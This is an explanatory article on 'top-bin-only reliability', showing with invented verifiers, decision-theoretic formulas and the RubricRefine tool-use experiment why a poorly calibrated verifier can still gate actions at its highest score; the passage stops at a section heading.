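# Top-bin-only reliability: when a poorly calibrated verifier can still gate decisions at its highest score

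## What a verifier score, a score bin and a gate are

A system that checks answers has top-bin-only reliability when its highest score can be trusted, whether or not its lower scores can be. This property matters when an action is allowed only at the highest score. For example, a software agent that has to book a hotel with a gym and no pool might write a short program that calls a booking tool. Before the program runs, a second language model grades the code from 1 to 10 against a checklist. The program runs only if it scores 10, and any lower score sends it back for revision.

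*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system much like this. In its worked example, the first draft passes "-pool" to the booking tool as if it were a hotel preference, a mistake that would not have raised an error when the code ran. The grader flags it, the second draft filters out the pool after the call instead, the grader gives that draft 10 out of 10, and the code runs. The system is a little laxer than the plain version above, which never runs a draft that scores below 10. If no draft reaches 10 within the allowed revisions, *RubricRefine* runs the best-scoring one anyway, so a 10 is only a condition for stopping early.

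### Verifiers and gates

The grader in this example is a verifier, a model, program or person that scores an output for correctness without knowing the answer for certain. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that takes a query and a response and returns a number. This definition covers reward models, which are networks trained to rate responses, and ordinary language models prompted to act as judges. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) calls such a verifier weak and contrasts it with strong verification, such as human inspection or running the code, whose yes or no is treated as the truth. Weak verifiers are used because strong verification takes too many resources to apply to every output.

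A weak verifier's score is evidence that an output is correct, not proof. *Veritas* (2026), a work on verifiers for agent tasks, points out that neither the verifier's source code nor a leaderboard shows how strong that evidence is. Measuring it requires running the verifier on outputs whose correctness is known by other means.

A gate is a rule that allows an action only if the score reaches a set threshold, here the maximum. The action might be running code, accepting an answer or ending a round of revisions. Anthropic's documentation page *Define outcomes* describes a gate in its commercial agent platform. A grader with a separate context window checks the agent's work against a written rubric, and the agent keeps revising until the grader returns "satisfied" or the iterations run out (three by default, twenty at most). For this gate, the grader has two scores, pass and not yet.

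Two numbers describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of all outputs that land in the top bin, the group with the verifier's highest score, and so pass the gate. Top-bin accuracy is the share of those outputs that are correct. Both are similar to measures in the older literature on selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the trade-off between coverage and accuracy to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. That literature usually reports selective risk, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines as the average loss over the accepted cases. If every wrong answer counts as a loss of one, top-bin accuracy is one minus the selective risk.

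### Bins, calibration and its usual measure

A score bin is the set of outputs that received the same score, or scores in the same narrow range. A grader that scores from 1 to 10 in whole numbers produces ten bins. Dividing a score of 8 by ten gives 0.8, but that doesn't necessarily mean the output has an 80% chance of being correct.

Global calibration means that this reading is right in every bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. The strict form, given in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), requires that for every value *v* the predictor ever outputs, however rarely, the average outcome among the cases scored *v* equals *v*.

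A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a verifier is by plotting the accuracy in each bin against the average score in that bin. The verifier is calibrated in bins that fall on the diagonal, overconfident in bins below it and underconfident in bins above it. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number and does take bin size into account. With *N* outputs sorted into *M* bins, where bin *B<sub>m</sub>* has accuracy acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) and average score conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*),

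$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Each bin contributes its gap between score and accuracy, multiplied by its share of the cases. Zero is perfect.

Measured calibration depends on where the bin edges fall. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) examined a DenseNet image classifier that was badly miscalibrated at confidences between 0.90 and 0.96. The usual ten bins hid the error because it averaged out within the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, and it took 50 bins to expose it. Language models make the problem worse by favouring round numbers. When they state their confidence from 0 to 100, most answers fall on two or three values such as 95 and 100, according to *Rescaling confidence* (2026). A ten-bin diagram merges those two values, even though a gate set at 100 accepts answers scored 100 and rejects those scored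 95. Anyone evaluating a gate at the maximum score should therefore give that score its own bin.

AUROC measures ranking ability. It is the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so inflating all of a model's confidences by the same amount changes its calibration but not its AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) observe in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*.

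### The property itself

A verifier has top-bin-only reliability, for a required level *r*, if

$$P(\text{correct}\mid s=s_{\max})\;\ge\; r,$$

where *s* is the score and *s*<sub>max</sub> the highest score the verifier can give. How large *r* must be depends on what a wrong action costs compared with a missed one. The probability refers to some particular stream of outputs, so the property belongs to a verifier and its inputs together.

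Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, state a close variant of this inequality for language models that judge which of two responses is better. They require the judge to agree with the human majority with probability at least 1 − α whenever its confidence reaches a threshold λ, which they choose using a small set of human-labelled cases. If λ is raised to the top of the scale, only cases in the top bin are accepted.

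The property is weaker than calibration in two ways. It places no condition on lower scores, and it sets only a minimum accuracy, *r*, for the top score. Suppose a top bin labelled 1.0 has an accuracy of 0.9. The bin is overconfident by 0.1, so the verifier fails the strict definition, but the gate is good enough if the task requires an accuracy of 0.85. If another verifier's highest possible score is 0.8 and 95% of the outputs that receive it are correct, the gap is larger, at 0.15, but it doesn't harm the gate because the score understates accuracy. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split calibration error exactly into overconfident and underconfident parts. In the top bin, only overconfidence can harm the gate, and only when it takes accuracy below *r*.

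LeVine and colleagues call verifiers of this kind "top-bin-only calibrated". "Reliable" is a safer word than "calibrated", since a verifier can qualify without being calibrated in any bin.

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) notes that a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% risk but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% mark that triggers treatment. It proposes an intermediate measure, cutoff calibration error, which checks calibration over whole intervals of scores and takes the error on the worst one, so that all decision makers can apply their own thresholds. A gate fixed at the maximum score has a threshold that does not move, so it requires calibration on only one interval and in one direction.

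The inequality also doesn't constrain coverage, the share of outputs that get the top score. A verifier could satisfy it by giving its top score to only one output in every ten thousand, and only when that output is obviously correct. Such a verifier would be useless as a gate, so top-bin accuracy and coverage have to be quoted together.

### Two invented verifiers

Global calibration, as measured by ECE, does not imply top-bin reliability, or vice versa. Two made-up verifiers show this. Each assigns one of four scores to each of 1,000 outputs.

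| Score | Verifier A: outputs | Verifier A: accuracy | Verifier B: outputs | Verifier B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 200 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 0.20 | 360 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.40 | 380 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 200 | 0.98 | 20 | 0.60 |

Verifier A's lower scores are close to nonsense. Outputs that it scores 0.25 are correct three times as often as outputs that it scores 0.50. The gaps in its four bins are 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.02, and weighting them by bin size gives

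0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.269,

a terrible ECE. But a gate at 1.0 lets through 200 outputs, of which 4 are wrong.

Verifier B's scores match its labels exactly in three of the four bins. The fourth bin has a gap of 0.40 and holds 2% of the cases, so the ECE is 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, which most people would call excellent. But 8 of the 20 outputs that its gate lets through are wrong, an error rate of 40%.

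AUROC is also higher for B, at about 0.71 compared with 0.66 for A, so a buyer who relied on both standard measures would choose B, which is the worse gate.

This happens because ECE weights each bin by its size, so the top bin can never add more to ECE than its own coverage. If all 20 of B's gated outputs were wrong, its ECE would still be only 0.02. If the top bin is labelled 1.0 and stands alone, this roughly guarantees that its gap is at most the ECE divided by its coverage. With an ECE of 0.02 and half of all outputs in the top bin, top-bin accuracy must be at least 0.96. For B the bound is 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.40, which equals its actual gap. For A the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. A low ECE is therefore some evidence that a gate is reliable if it opens often, but very little if it opens rarely. Gopalan and Hu describe the same weakness in medicine, where a risk predictor can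 be calibrated over the whole population but wrong for patients with a particular history, because the group is too small to affect the overall error much.

Maximum calibration error, which uses the worst bin instead of the average, also barely distinguishes A from B. It is 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B, even though their gates are very different. A's figure comes from bins on which no action depends. Bins with few samples can also distort the measure, so *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to be calibrated, omits it.

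Real confidence signals can have a low ECE for reasons that don't make them useful for a gate. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several such signals on 842 test questions, about 28% of which the models answered correctly. The models' stated confidence, after calibration, had the lowest ECE, 0.033 with ten bins, because it stayed near the overall success rate. In nine of the ten experimental conditions it never went above 0.50, so a gate set at 0.9 would never have opened. A signal based on behavioural consensus had twice the ECE, at 0.068, but also twice the resolution, meaning that accuracy varied much more from one bin to another. A gate needs that variation, with the high accuracy in the top bin.

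### Three uses of a score

People use a verifier's score as a probability, to rank candidates, and to trigger a gate. Much of the confusion about whether a verifier is "good enough" comes from treating the score as if it had only one use.

Reading a score as a probability requires global calibration. For example, an operator might add up the scores to estimate how many of the 1,000 outputs are correct. Verifier B's scores add up to 545, close to the 537 outputs that are correct, while Verifier A's add up to 625 when only 496 are correct. Calibration also lets people with different stakes use the same scores. In an example from Gopalan and Hu, someone who minds getting wet nine times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing should take the umbrella whenever a calibrated forecast puts the chance of rain at 10% or more, and someone with other priorities can apply a different cutoff to the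 same forecast. Kiyani and colleagues also assume that the weak verifier is calibrated when they derive their policy, which accepts outputs with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest to strong verification.

Best-of-N selection draws N candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so it depends on ranking. The scores can be far off as long as their order is right wherever the candidates fall. If verifier A scores one candidate 0.25 and another 0.75, selection keeps the one scored 0.75, which is correct 40% of the time, and discards the one scored 0.25, which is correct 60% of the time. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful ranking. A verifier that assigns every output the overall success rate has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions this degenerate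 case as a reason to report both measures.

Gating only requires the inequality to hold for the top bin. If a gate on verifier A receives the same two candidates, it sends both back for revision even though their scores are in the wrong order, because 0.25 and 0.75 lead to the same action. LeVine and colleagues explicitly distinguish ranking from stopping, and their tool-use experiment uses one verifier for both.

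People building a gate have little published data to work from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result, which would help people who read scores as probabilities. But verifier B would still rank above verifier A on ECE, and someone deciding whether code may run on a score of 10 out of 10 would need to know the accuracy of the top bin, the coverage, and the number of test cases behind them.

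## Decision theory: why a gate depends on one bin

A gate at the maximum score has consequences only through the outputs that pass it. Suppose that accepting a correct output gains *g*, accepting a wrong one costs *c*, and not accepting is worth 0. Let κ be the coverage and *p* the top-bin accuracy. Then a share κ*p* of all outputs pass and are correct, a share κ(1 − *p*) pass and are wrong, and the average value per output is

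$$V=\kappa\,\bigl(p\,g-(1-p)\,c\bigr)=\kappa\,(g+c)\,(p-p_0),\qquad p_0=\frac{c}{g+c}.$$

The quantity *p*<sub>0</sub> is the break-even accuracy. If a wrong hotel booking loses nine times what a right one gains, *p*<sub>0</sub> is 0.9, and a gate whose top bin is 95% accurate is worth having. Coverage determines the size of the gain or loss but can't turn a loss into a gain. The formula doesn't include any other bin's accuracy, so replacing all the lower scores with random numbers below the maximum would leave *V* unchanged.

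Setting the value of not accepting to 0 is a simplification, because a rejected draft usually goes back for revision, which may be worth something. If revision is worth *a* on average, regardless of the draft, break-even accuracy rises to (*c* + *a*)/(*g* + *c*). In the hotel example, if *a* is half the gain from a right booking, break-even accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.95.

Refusing a correct output may also do more harm than refusing a wrong one. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) handles this as medical decision theory does, with a separate utility for each of the four combinations of action and truth. *g* is the difference in utility between accepting and refusing a correct output, and *c* is the difference between refusing and accepting a wrong one. The paper quotes figures for colorectal cancer in which a missed case has a utility of −100, a detected case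 −11, a false alarm −1 and a healthy patient left alone 0. This makes *g* 89 and *c* 1, so a doctor should act on any risk above 1 in 90. A gate at the maximum score suits the opposite situation, where a wrong action does much more harm than a missed one.

Rothblum and Yona also prove the general version of the formula, in which the net benefit of any threshold rule is a sum over the bins at or above the threshold. Each bin contributes its size times its accuracy minus the break-even accuracy, with the subtraction done first. When the threshold is at the maximum score, only the top bin's term remains.

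### Two users of one verifier

Verifier A, the invented verifier with nearly meaningless lower scores, can serve one user perfectly and another badly. Suppose both users trust the scores, so they read each score as a probability and accept an output whenever that probability is at least their break-even accuracy. Both gain 1 from accepting a correct output. The first user loses 9 from accepting a wrong one, and the second loses 1. The table shows how much accepting each bin adds to the average value per output.

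| Score | Share of outputs | Accuracy | Value added if *c* = 9 | Value added if *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.600 | +0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.20 | −2.100 | −0.180 |
| 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.40 | −1.500 | −0.060 |
| 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.98 | +0.160 | +0.192 |

The first user, whose break-even accuracy is 0.9, accepts only the outputs scored 1.00 and gets 0.160 per output. No other use of these scores would give a higher payoff, so miscalibration does not reduce what this user gets.

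The second user has a break-even accuracy of 0.5 and accepts the three upper bins, since a score of exactly 0.50 counts as good enough. The result is −0.048 per output, worse than accepting nothing. The best policy using the same scores accepts the outputs scored 0.25 and 1.00, refuses those in between, and yields 0.232. Trusting the scores therefore leaves this user 0.280 per output worse off than the best policy. A gate that accepts only outputs scored 1.00 would yield 0.192.

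Gopalan and Hu give the rule behind these results. A miscalibrated bin causes a loss for a user who trusts its score only if the user's break-even threshold lies between that score and the bin's true accuracy. Otherwise the score and the accuracy lead to the same action. When there is a loss, in the units used here it equals the bin's share of outputs times (*g* + *c*) times the distance between the bin's accuracy and the threshold.

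By this rule, users lose nothing by trusting verifier A if their break-even accuracy is above 0.75 and up to 0.98, or if it is 0.20 or below, in which case they correctly accept everything. Users with any other break-even accuracy lose something.

### One task or every task

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, separate these two questions formally. For a fixed decision task, they measure how much a trusting user's payoff would rise if each score were replaced by the true frequency behind it. This fixed-task loss is 0 for verifier A's first user and 0.280 for the second. In their example, a forecaster says 40% on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the ECE is 0.2. But someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or more would do the same with perfectly calibrated forecasts, so the fixed-task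 loss is 0.

Their second measure, calibration decision loss, is the largest fixed-task loss over all tasks whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is at least the square of the ECE and at most twice the ECE. For verifier A that means between 0.072 and 0.538, and the second user's task already puts it at 0.280 or more. (Paying 1 for each correct output accepted and each wrong output refused gives the same task with payoffs of 0 and 1.)

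The two bounds are far apart because miscalibration can be concentrated at a threshold or spread out. Gopalan and Hu give an example of each. If a predictor always outputs 0.5 and the true probability is 0.5 + ε, a user with equal stakes loses 2ε. If a predictor overstates every probability by ε across a continuous range of scores, the error changes decisions in only a small fraction of cases at any one threshold, and the loss is about ε².

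Someone who runs a single gate and knows the loss from each outcome needs only the fixed-task loss. The worst-case loss over all tasks also accounts for users who will never see the scores.

### What other kinds of calibration demand

Several definitions fall between calibration in every bin and reliability in one bin. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes decision calibration, which requires that users whose loss functions belong to a chosen set can work out their average loss in advance from the predictions alone. If the set contains every loss function, decision calibration is the same as full calibration.

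Zhao and colleagues treat a classifier that may abstain, which resembles a gate, as a special case. It loses 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and β for "I don't know". They prove that decision calibration for every β between 0 and 1 is equivalent to ordinary confidence calibration. But a gate has one β, with a break-even accuracy of 1 − β. For a single gate where refusing is worth 0, decision calibration only requires the average score of the accepted outputs to equal their accuracy.

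Top-bin-only reliability is weaker than this reduced condition, because it is an inequality rather than an equation. Verifier A misses the equation by 0.02. Its first user, who reads 1.00 as certainty, expects 0.200 per output and gets 0.160. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the two guarantees of perfect calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets". This user has no regrets, since no other rule would have done better, but gets a small surprise. Relabelling the top score as 0.98 would remove the surprise without changing any decision.

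Threshold calibration comes from regression, where a forecast is a probability distribution over a number. In an example from *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a hospital books a new patient if a current one is likely to leave within three days. Threshold calibration requires forecasts to be calibrated on average among the cases on each side of every possible threshold. The paper proves that this is exactly what is needed to predict the loss of any threshold decision correctly.

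For a verifier that scores outputs as right or wrong, the nearest equivalent is that the average score must match accuracy both above and below each cut. If this holds at every cut, it holds in every bin, so it amounts to global calibration. At the single cut below 1.00, verifier A nearly meets the condition above the cut but fails it below, where the average score is 0.53 and the accuracy is 0.375. Its user would therefore overestimate how many good outputs the gate sends back, but the quality of the accepted outputs would not change.

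Cutoff calibration error, the interval-based measure from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, is

$$\sup_{I}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-s)\,\mathbf{1}\{s\in I\}\bigr]\bigr|,$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, *s* is the score and *I* ranges over all intervals of scores. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues study the same quantity as interval-restricted calibration error. Verifier A's worst interval runs from 0.50 to 1.00 and gives an error of 0.199, so A fails badly. Verifier B, the one with a low ECE and a bad top bin, gets 0.008. The measure has the same blind spot for small bins as ECE. Dividing the error on the top score alone by its coverage brings back the gap that matters to a gate.

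The guarantee that comes with cutoff calibration is more useful here than the measure itself. It compares trusting the scores with monotone rules only, which never refuse a higher score while accepting a lower one. Other rules are impractical, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast was between 20% and 50%. Verifier A's second user could have got 0.232 only with a non-monotone rule, which accepts outputs scored 0.25 and refuses those scored 0.75. The best monotone rule for this user is the gate at 1.00, which gets 0.192. If non-monotone rules are excluded, a gate at the top is therefore the best use of verifier A for both users.

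A calibration measure can also be too lenient for gates. Distance from calibration is how far the scores are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* gives an example in which three quarters of cases are positive. A predictor scores the positive cases just under 0.75 and the negative cases just over 0.75. The predictor's distance from calibration is almost zero, because always predicting 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, but a gate at its highest score would accept only negative cases, which are the wrong outputs.

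### The case for calibrating every bin

All of this assumes one gate with fixed losses. Many verifiers have several users, and their developers often don't know what those users' losses will be. Zhao and colleagues describe a company that sells one skin-disease model to many clinics, each with its own treatments and its own losses, which can change when a new treatment arrives. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, see calibration as a bridge between the people who train a model and the people who use it. If the scores are calibrated, users can later set thresholds for any loss function, and the resulting decisions are the best available from those scores.

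Conversely, Gopalan and Hu prove that if trusting the scores is optimal for every decision task, the predictor must be perfectly calibrated. Any miscalibration therefore harms some possible user. Verifier A's miscalibration harms the second user, who would be much better off with verifier B. With equal stakes, trusting B's scores yields 0.194 per output, the most that any use of them can yield.

Costs can also change for the same user. Suppose the hotel starts to offer free cancellation, so a wrong booking costs 1 instead of 9. With a calibrated verifier, the operator can immediately lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. An operator who knows only that the top bin is reliable can safely keep the old gate, but would need to check more outputs to justify lowering it. If the cost instead rises to 99, the break-even accuracy becomes 0.99 and verifier A's gate loses 0.200 per output. The operator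 can't fix this by raising the threshold, because the gate already accepts only outputs in the top bin.

These are strong reasons to calibrate a verifier that many people will use. They matter less for a verifier built into one product, where it controls one action and the costs rarely change. The owner can measure the top bin again when the costs do change, and calibrating the other bins gains nothing in the meantime.

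### Accept, check or reject

A rule with three outcomes needs more of the scale. Kiyani and colleagues choose when to accept an output, reject it or send it for a strong check by minimising

$$\Pr(\text{check})+\lambda_1\Pr(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong})+\lambda_2\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{correct}),$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> set the price of the two kinds of error relative to a check. They prove that if the weak verifier is calibrated, some optimal policy has two thresholds, a lower one for rejecting and an upper one for accepting, with checks in between.

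The proof compares the losses from three actions at score *w*. Checking an output has a loss of 1. Accepting it has a loss of λ<sub>1</sub>(1 − *w*)/α<sub>0</sub>, where α<sub>0</sub> is the share of all outputs that are wrong, and rejecting it has a loss of λ<sub>2</sub>*w*/α<sub>1</sub>, where α<sub>1</sub> is the share that are correct. As the score rises, the loss from accepting falls and the loss from rejecting grows, so accepting is best at the top of the scale and rejecting is best at the bottom. If half of all outputs are correct, λ<sub>1</sub> = 5 and λ<sub>2</sub> = 5/3 put the threshold for accepting at 0.9 and the threshold for rejecting at 0.3, with outputs in between sent for checking.

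Calibration alone doesn't let the policy skip many checks, since a verifier that always reports the average success rate is also calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues use "sharpness" to mean how often scores fall near 0 or 1, where the system can safely skip the check.

Verifier A is not calibrated, and about half of the outputs it scores are correct. With those thresholds, the system accepts outputs scored 1.00, checks those scored 0.50 or 0.75, and rejects those scored 0.25. Only 4 of the 200 accepted outputs are wrong, but 120 of the rejected outputs are correct, when their scores imply 50. The total loss on Kiyani and colleagues' measure is about 1.04, slightly worse than the loss of 1 from checking every output. A simpler policy that accepts at 1.00 and checks everything else has a loss of about 0.84.

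A top-bin-only verifier can therefore save strong checks by accepting, but it can't justify rejecting anything unchecked. That would take a reliable bottom bin as well, measured in the same way. The middle of the scale could still be nonsense, since every output there gets a check. (Kiyani and colleagues' own online algorithm drops the calibration assumption.)

### The objection to thresholds on raw scores

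Researchers in speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, have argued for years about thresholds on uncalibrated scores. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, find no advantage in such thresholds except that they seem simple. They want the verifier to output a calibrated likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the score is if the speakers are the same than if they are different. The user then accepts if the ratio is at least

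$$\frac{C_{\text{fa}}\,(1-\pi)}{C_{\text{miss}}\,\pi},$$

where *C*<sub>fa</sub> and *C*<sub>miss</sub> are the costs of a false acceptance and a miss, and π is the share of trials in which the speakers really are the same. When the costs or π change, the threshold changes with them.

Brümmer and colleagues mainly criticize the practice of choosing a raw threshold that lets through a fixed share of impostors, say 1%. Users like this because it seems to let them avoid stating any costs. Brümmer and colleagues reply that the costs matter whether or not anyone states them, and that a badly chosen false-acceptance rate does the same damage as badly chosen costs. The rate is also exactly 1% only on the data used to set the threshold.

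Much of this criticism applies to gates at the maximum score. "Run the code if it gets 10 out of 10" is a raw threshold, and people often set it without asking how much harm running faulty code would do or how often code that scores 10 is faulty.

But the same paper contains the best reply. If the costs and π are fixed, a user can use labelled trials to choose the raw threshold with the lowest average cost. Brümmer and colleagues accept that this approximates the optimal threshold, provided that higher scores are always stronger evidence. Comparing a measured top-bin accuracy with *c*/(*g* + *c*) is a decision of this kind because it uses the costs explicitly. The user gives up flexibility, which matters only if the costs or the inputs change.

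They concede that calibration offers no guarantee on unseen data either. In their own experiment, one calibrated system separated speakers very well on a set of very clean recordings, with an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the miss and false-acceptance rates are equal) of about 0.1%. But its calibration failed on those recordings, and its decisions were far worse than decisions made from π alone, without using the recordings.

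Newer work on language models often sets thresholds on raw scores. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) needs the scores only to put answers in order. It sorts labelled answers from the highest score to the lowest and keeps a running total down the list. With a target error rate α, each wrong answer adds 1 − α and each correct one subtracts α. The method accepts as many answers as it can while the highest total so far, divided by the number of labelled answers, stays below zero by a safety margin γ.

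The gate treats answers with equal scores as one block, so the top bin passes or fails as a whole. It passes if its observed error rate is at most α − γ/κ, where κ is coverage, the fraction of all answers in the bin. The test is therefore stricter for small bins. With γ = 0.01 and α = 0.10, a top bin that holds half the answers can have an error rate of up to 8%, but one that holds a tenth must have no errors.

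### Shifting the threshold when calibration is in doubt

Rothblum and Yona ask what users should do if they know only that a predictor's calibration error is at most α. Trusting an overconfident top score can lead to large losses. If a predictor gives every case a score of 1 and 95% are positive, its calibration error is only 0.05. But if acting on a positive case gains 1 and acting on a negative case loses 99, acting on every case loses an average of 4 per case.

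They choose the threshold that minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best threshold in hindsight. If the break-even accuracy *p*<sub>0</sub> lies between α and 1 − α, the threshold stays at *p*<sub>0</sub>. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is above 1 − α, the threshold rises by an amount that depends on what α bounds. When α bounds the gap in the worst bin, the threshold becomes 2*p*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − α), and the user should never act if *p*<sub>0</sub> exceeds 1 − α/2. When α bounds the ECE, the threshold becomes α*p*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>), and the user should never act if *p*<sub>0</sub> exceeds 1/(1 + α). With α = 0.1 and *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.92, the threshold is 0.94 under the worst-bin bound, but under the ECE bound the user should never act.

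They tested this on trial data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. The risk model was noticeably less well calibrated for patients who had been short of oxygen before or at admission. At some thresholds, using the model for these patients was worse than using no model. Shifting the thresholds with α = 0.2 removed almost all of that harm. But in another test, a large α greatly reduced the clinical benefit once the model had enough training data to be well calibrated.

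The formulas are extremely overcautious for Verifier A. Its ECE is 0.269 and its worst gap is 0.35, so under both formulas a user with a break-even accuracy of 0.9 should never act. Yet the gate at 1.00 is worth 0.160 per output to that user. The formulas must cover every predictor with the same overall error, including some whose top bin is entirely wrong. Measuring the top bin's accuracy rules those out, so anyone who can label some of the outputs with the maximum score should do that instead of shifting the threshold based on ECE.

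### Safe gates that waste good outputs

A gate can meet its required accuracy and still reject most of the outputs it should accept. Suppose a verifier gives its top score to 5% of outputs, of which 99% are correct, and its second-highest score to another 50%, of which 97% are correct. If a user gains 1 from accepting a correct output and loses 9 from accepting a wrong one, accepting only the top bin yields an average of 0.045 per output. Accepting the second bin as well would add 0.350, so the top-bin gate captures about a ninth of the available value.

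*Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a threshold that was too strict. Jev, a model that detects alignment failures in AI systems, ranks cases well (median AUROC 0.905 across benchmarks), but at the default threshold of 0.5 it raises too few alarms on some benchmarks. Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled cases raised the median F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.706 to 0.793. On validated labels, though, the ten-label threshold lowered F1 by 0.025, so ten labels won't always be enough.

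*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) deals with waste more directly. Its system decides whether one sampled answer is good enough or whether to draw more. The gate relies partly on the lowest confidence at which the accepted answers' overall accuracy still meets a target.

Bins taken together can meet an accuracy target even when one of them loses value, because a very accurate top bin raises the average. Suppose verifier A had another bin just below the top, with 10% of outputs and an accuracy of 0.85. Accepting both bins would give an overall accuracy of about 0.94, above a target of 0.9. But for the user who loses 9 on each error, the extra bin loses 0.050 per output and reduces the gate's value from 0.160 to 0.110. Before lowering a gate, its owner should check that the newly admitted bin is above break-even accuracy by itself.

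## The tool-use experiment that separated stopping from ranking

LeVine and colleagues used one verifier both to rank drafts of a program and to decide when to stop revising them. With one of their models, choosing a draft by score did no better than running a single unchecked draft, while the loop that stopped at the highest score solved 85% of tasks. This is direct evidence that a gate at the highest score can work even when the lower scores rank drafts poorly. But the two uses also differed in ways other than how they used the score, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much those differences mattered.

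### From rubric to live run

RubricRefine prepares a program that calls tools, then runs it once. First, a language model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric, a checklist for that task alone. The items cover which tools the program must call, in what order and with what arguments, and exactly what it must print. The rubric then stays fixed while the drafts change.

A generator writes a draft, and the verifier marks each rubric item PASS or FAIL with a reason. It also lists the critical failures, gives revision instructions and assigns a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The prompt caps the score at 4 if the draft omits a required step or tool call, and at 7 if it fails any other critical check. Scores of 8 and 9 are for drafts with minor flaws whose core logic is ready to run. A 10 requires every critical item to pass. No separate program enforces these caps.

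A draft that scores below 10 goes back to the generator with the feedback, and the generator fixes the critical failures first. The loop ends at a score of 10, after five rounds, or after two consecutive rounds without a better score. The program then runs live once. LeVine and colleagues allow no second attempt because a tool call may have changed something in the world before the program fails.

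In one of their examples, the task is to decode the string 4d4f5252 using two tools, one that turns hexadecimal into letters and one that undoes a letter shift. The first draft undoes the shift first. It runs without an error and prints the wrong message, so a debugging loop that waits for errors has nothing to work on. The verifier gives the draft 3 and fails the items about the order of the calls. The second draft swaps the calls, gets 10 and prints the expected answer, KMPP. (According to the task's wording, the message was put into hexadecimal first and shifted afterwards, which would make the first draft's order the natural one. The verifier's order matches the answer key better than it matches the instruction.)

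### The benchmark

The tasks come from M3ToolEval. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) introduced this benchmark along with CodeAct, a method in which an agent acts by writing Python. The original benchmark has 82 tasks in five domains, but LeVine and colleagues' breakdown lists 48 in four families: 15 on travel planning, 17 on trade calculations, 8 on decoding messages and 8 on DNA sequences. A program succeeds only if its output matches the stored answer exactly.

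The experiment covered seven models, in most cases with the same model as generator and verifier. RubricRefine's average success rate was 0.86. With GPT-4.1, a single CodeAct draft solved 0.65 of the tasks and RubricRefine solved 0.85. Best-of-five selection with a task-specific rubric reached 0.76 and used almost twice as many tokens as RubricRefine, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. RubricRefine also doesn't depend on a model grading its own work, since success was 0.86 in three trials where Claude Sonnet 4.6 verified GPT-4.1's drafts.

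The experiment measured calibration by dividing each score by ten and comparing the result with whether the draft produced the right answer when executed. It included drafts the loop had sent back as well as those it accepted.

### Gemma's scores

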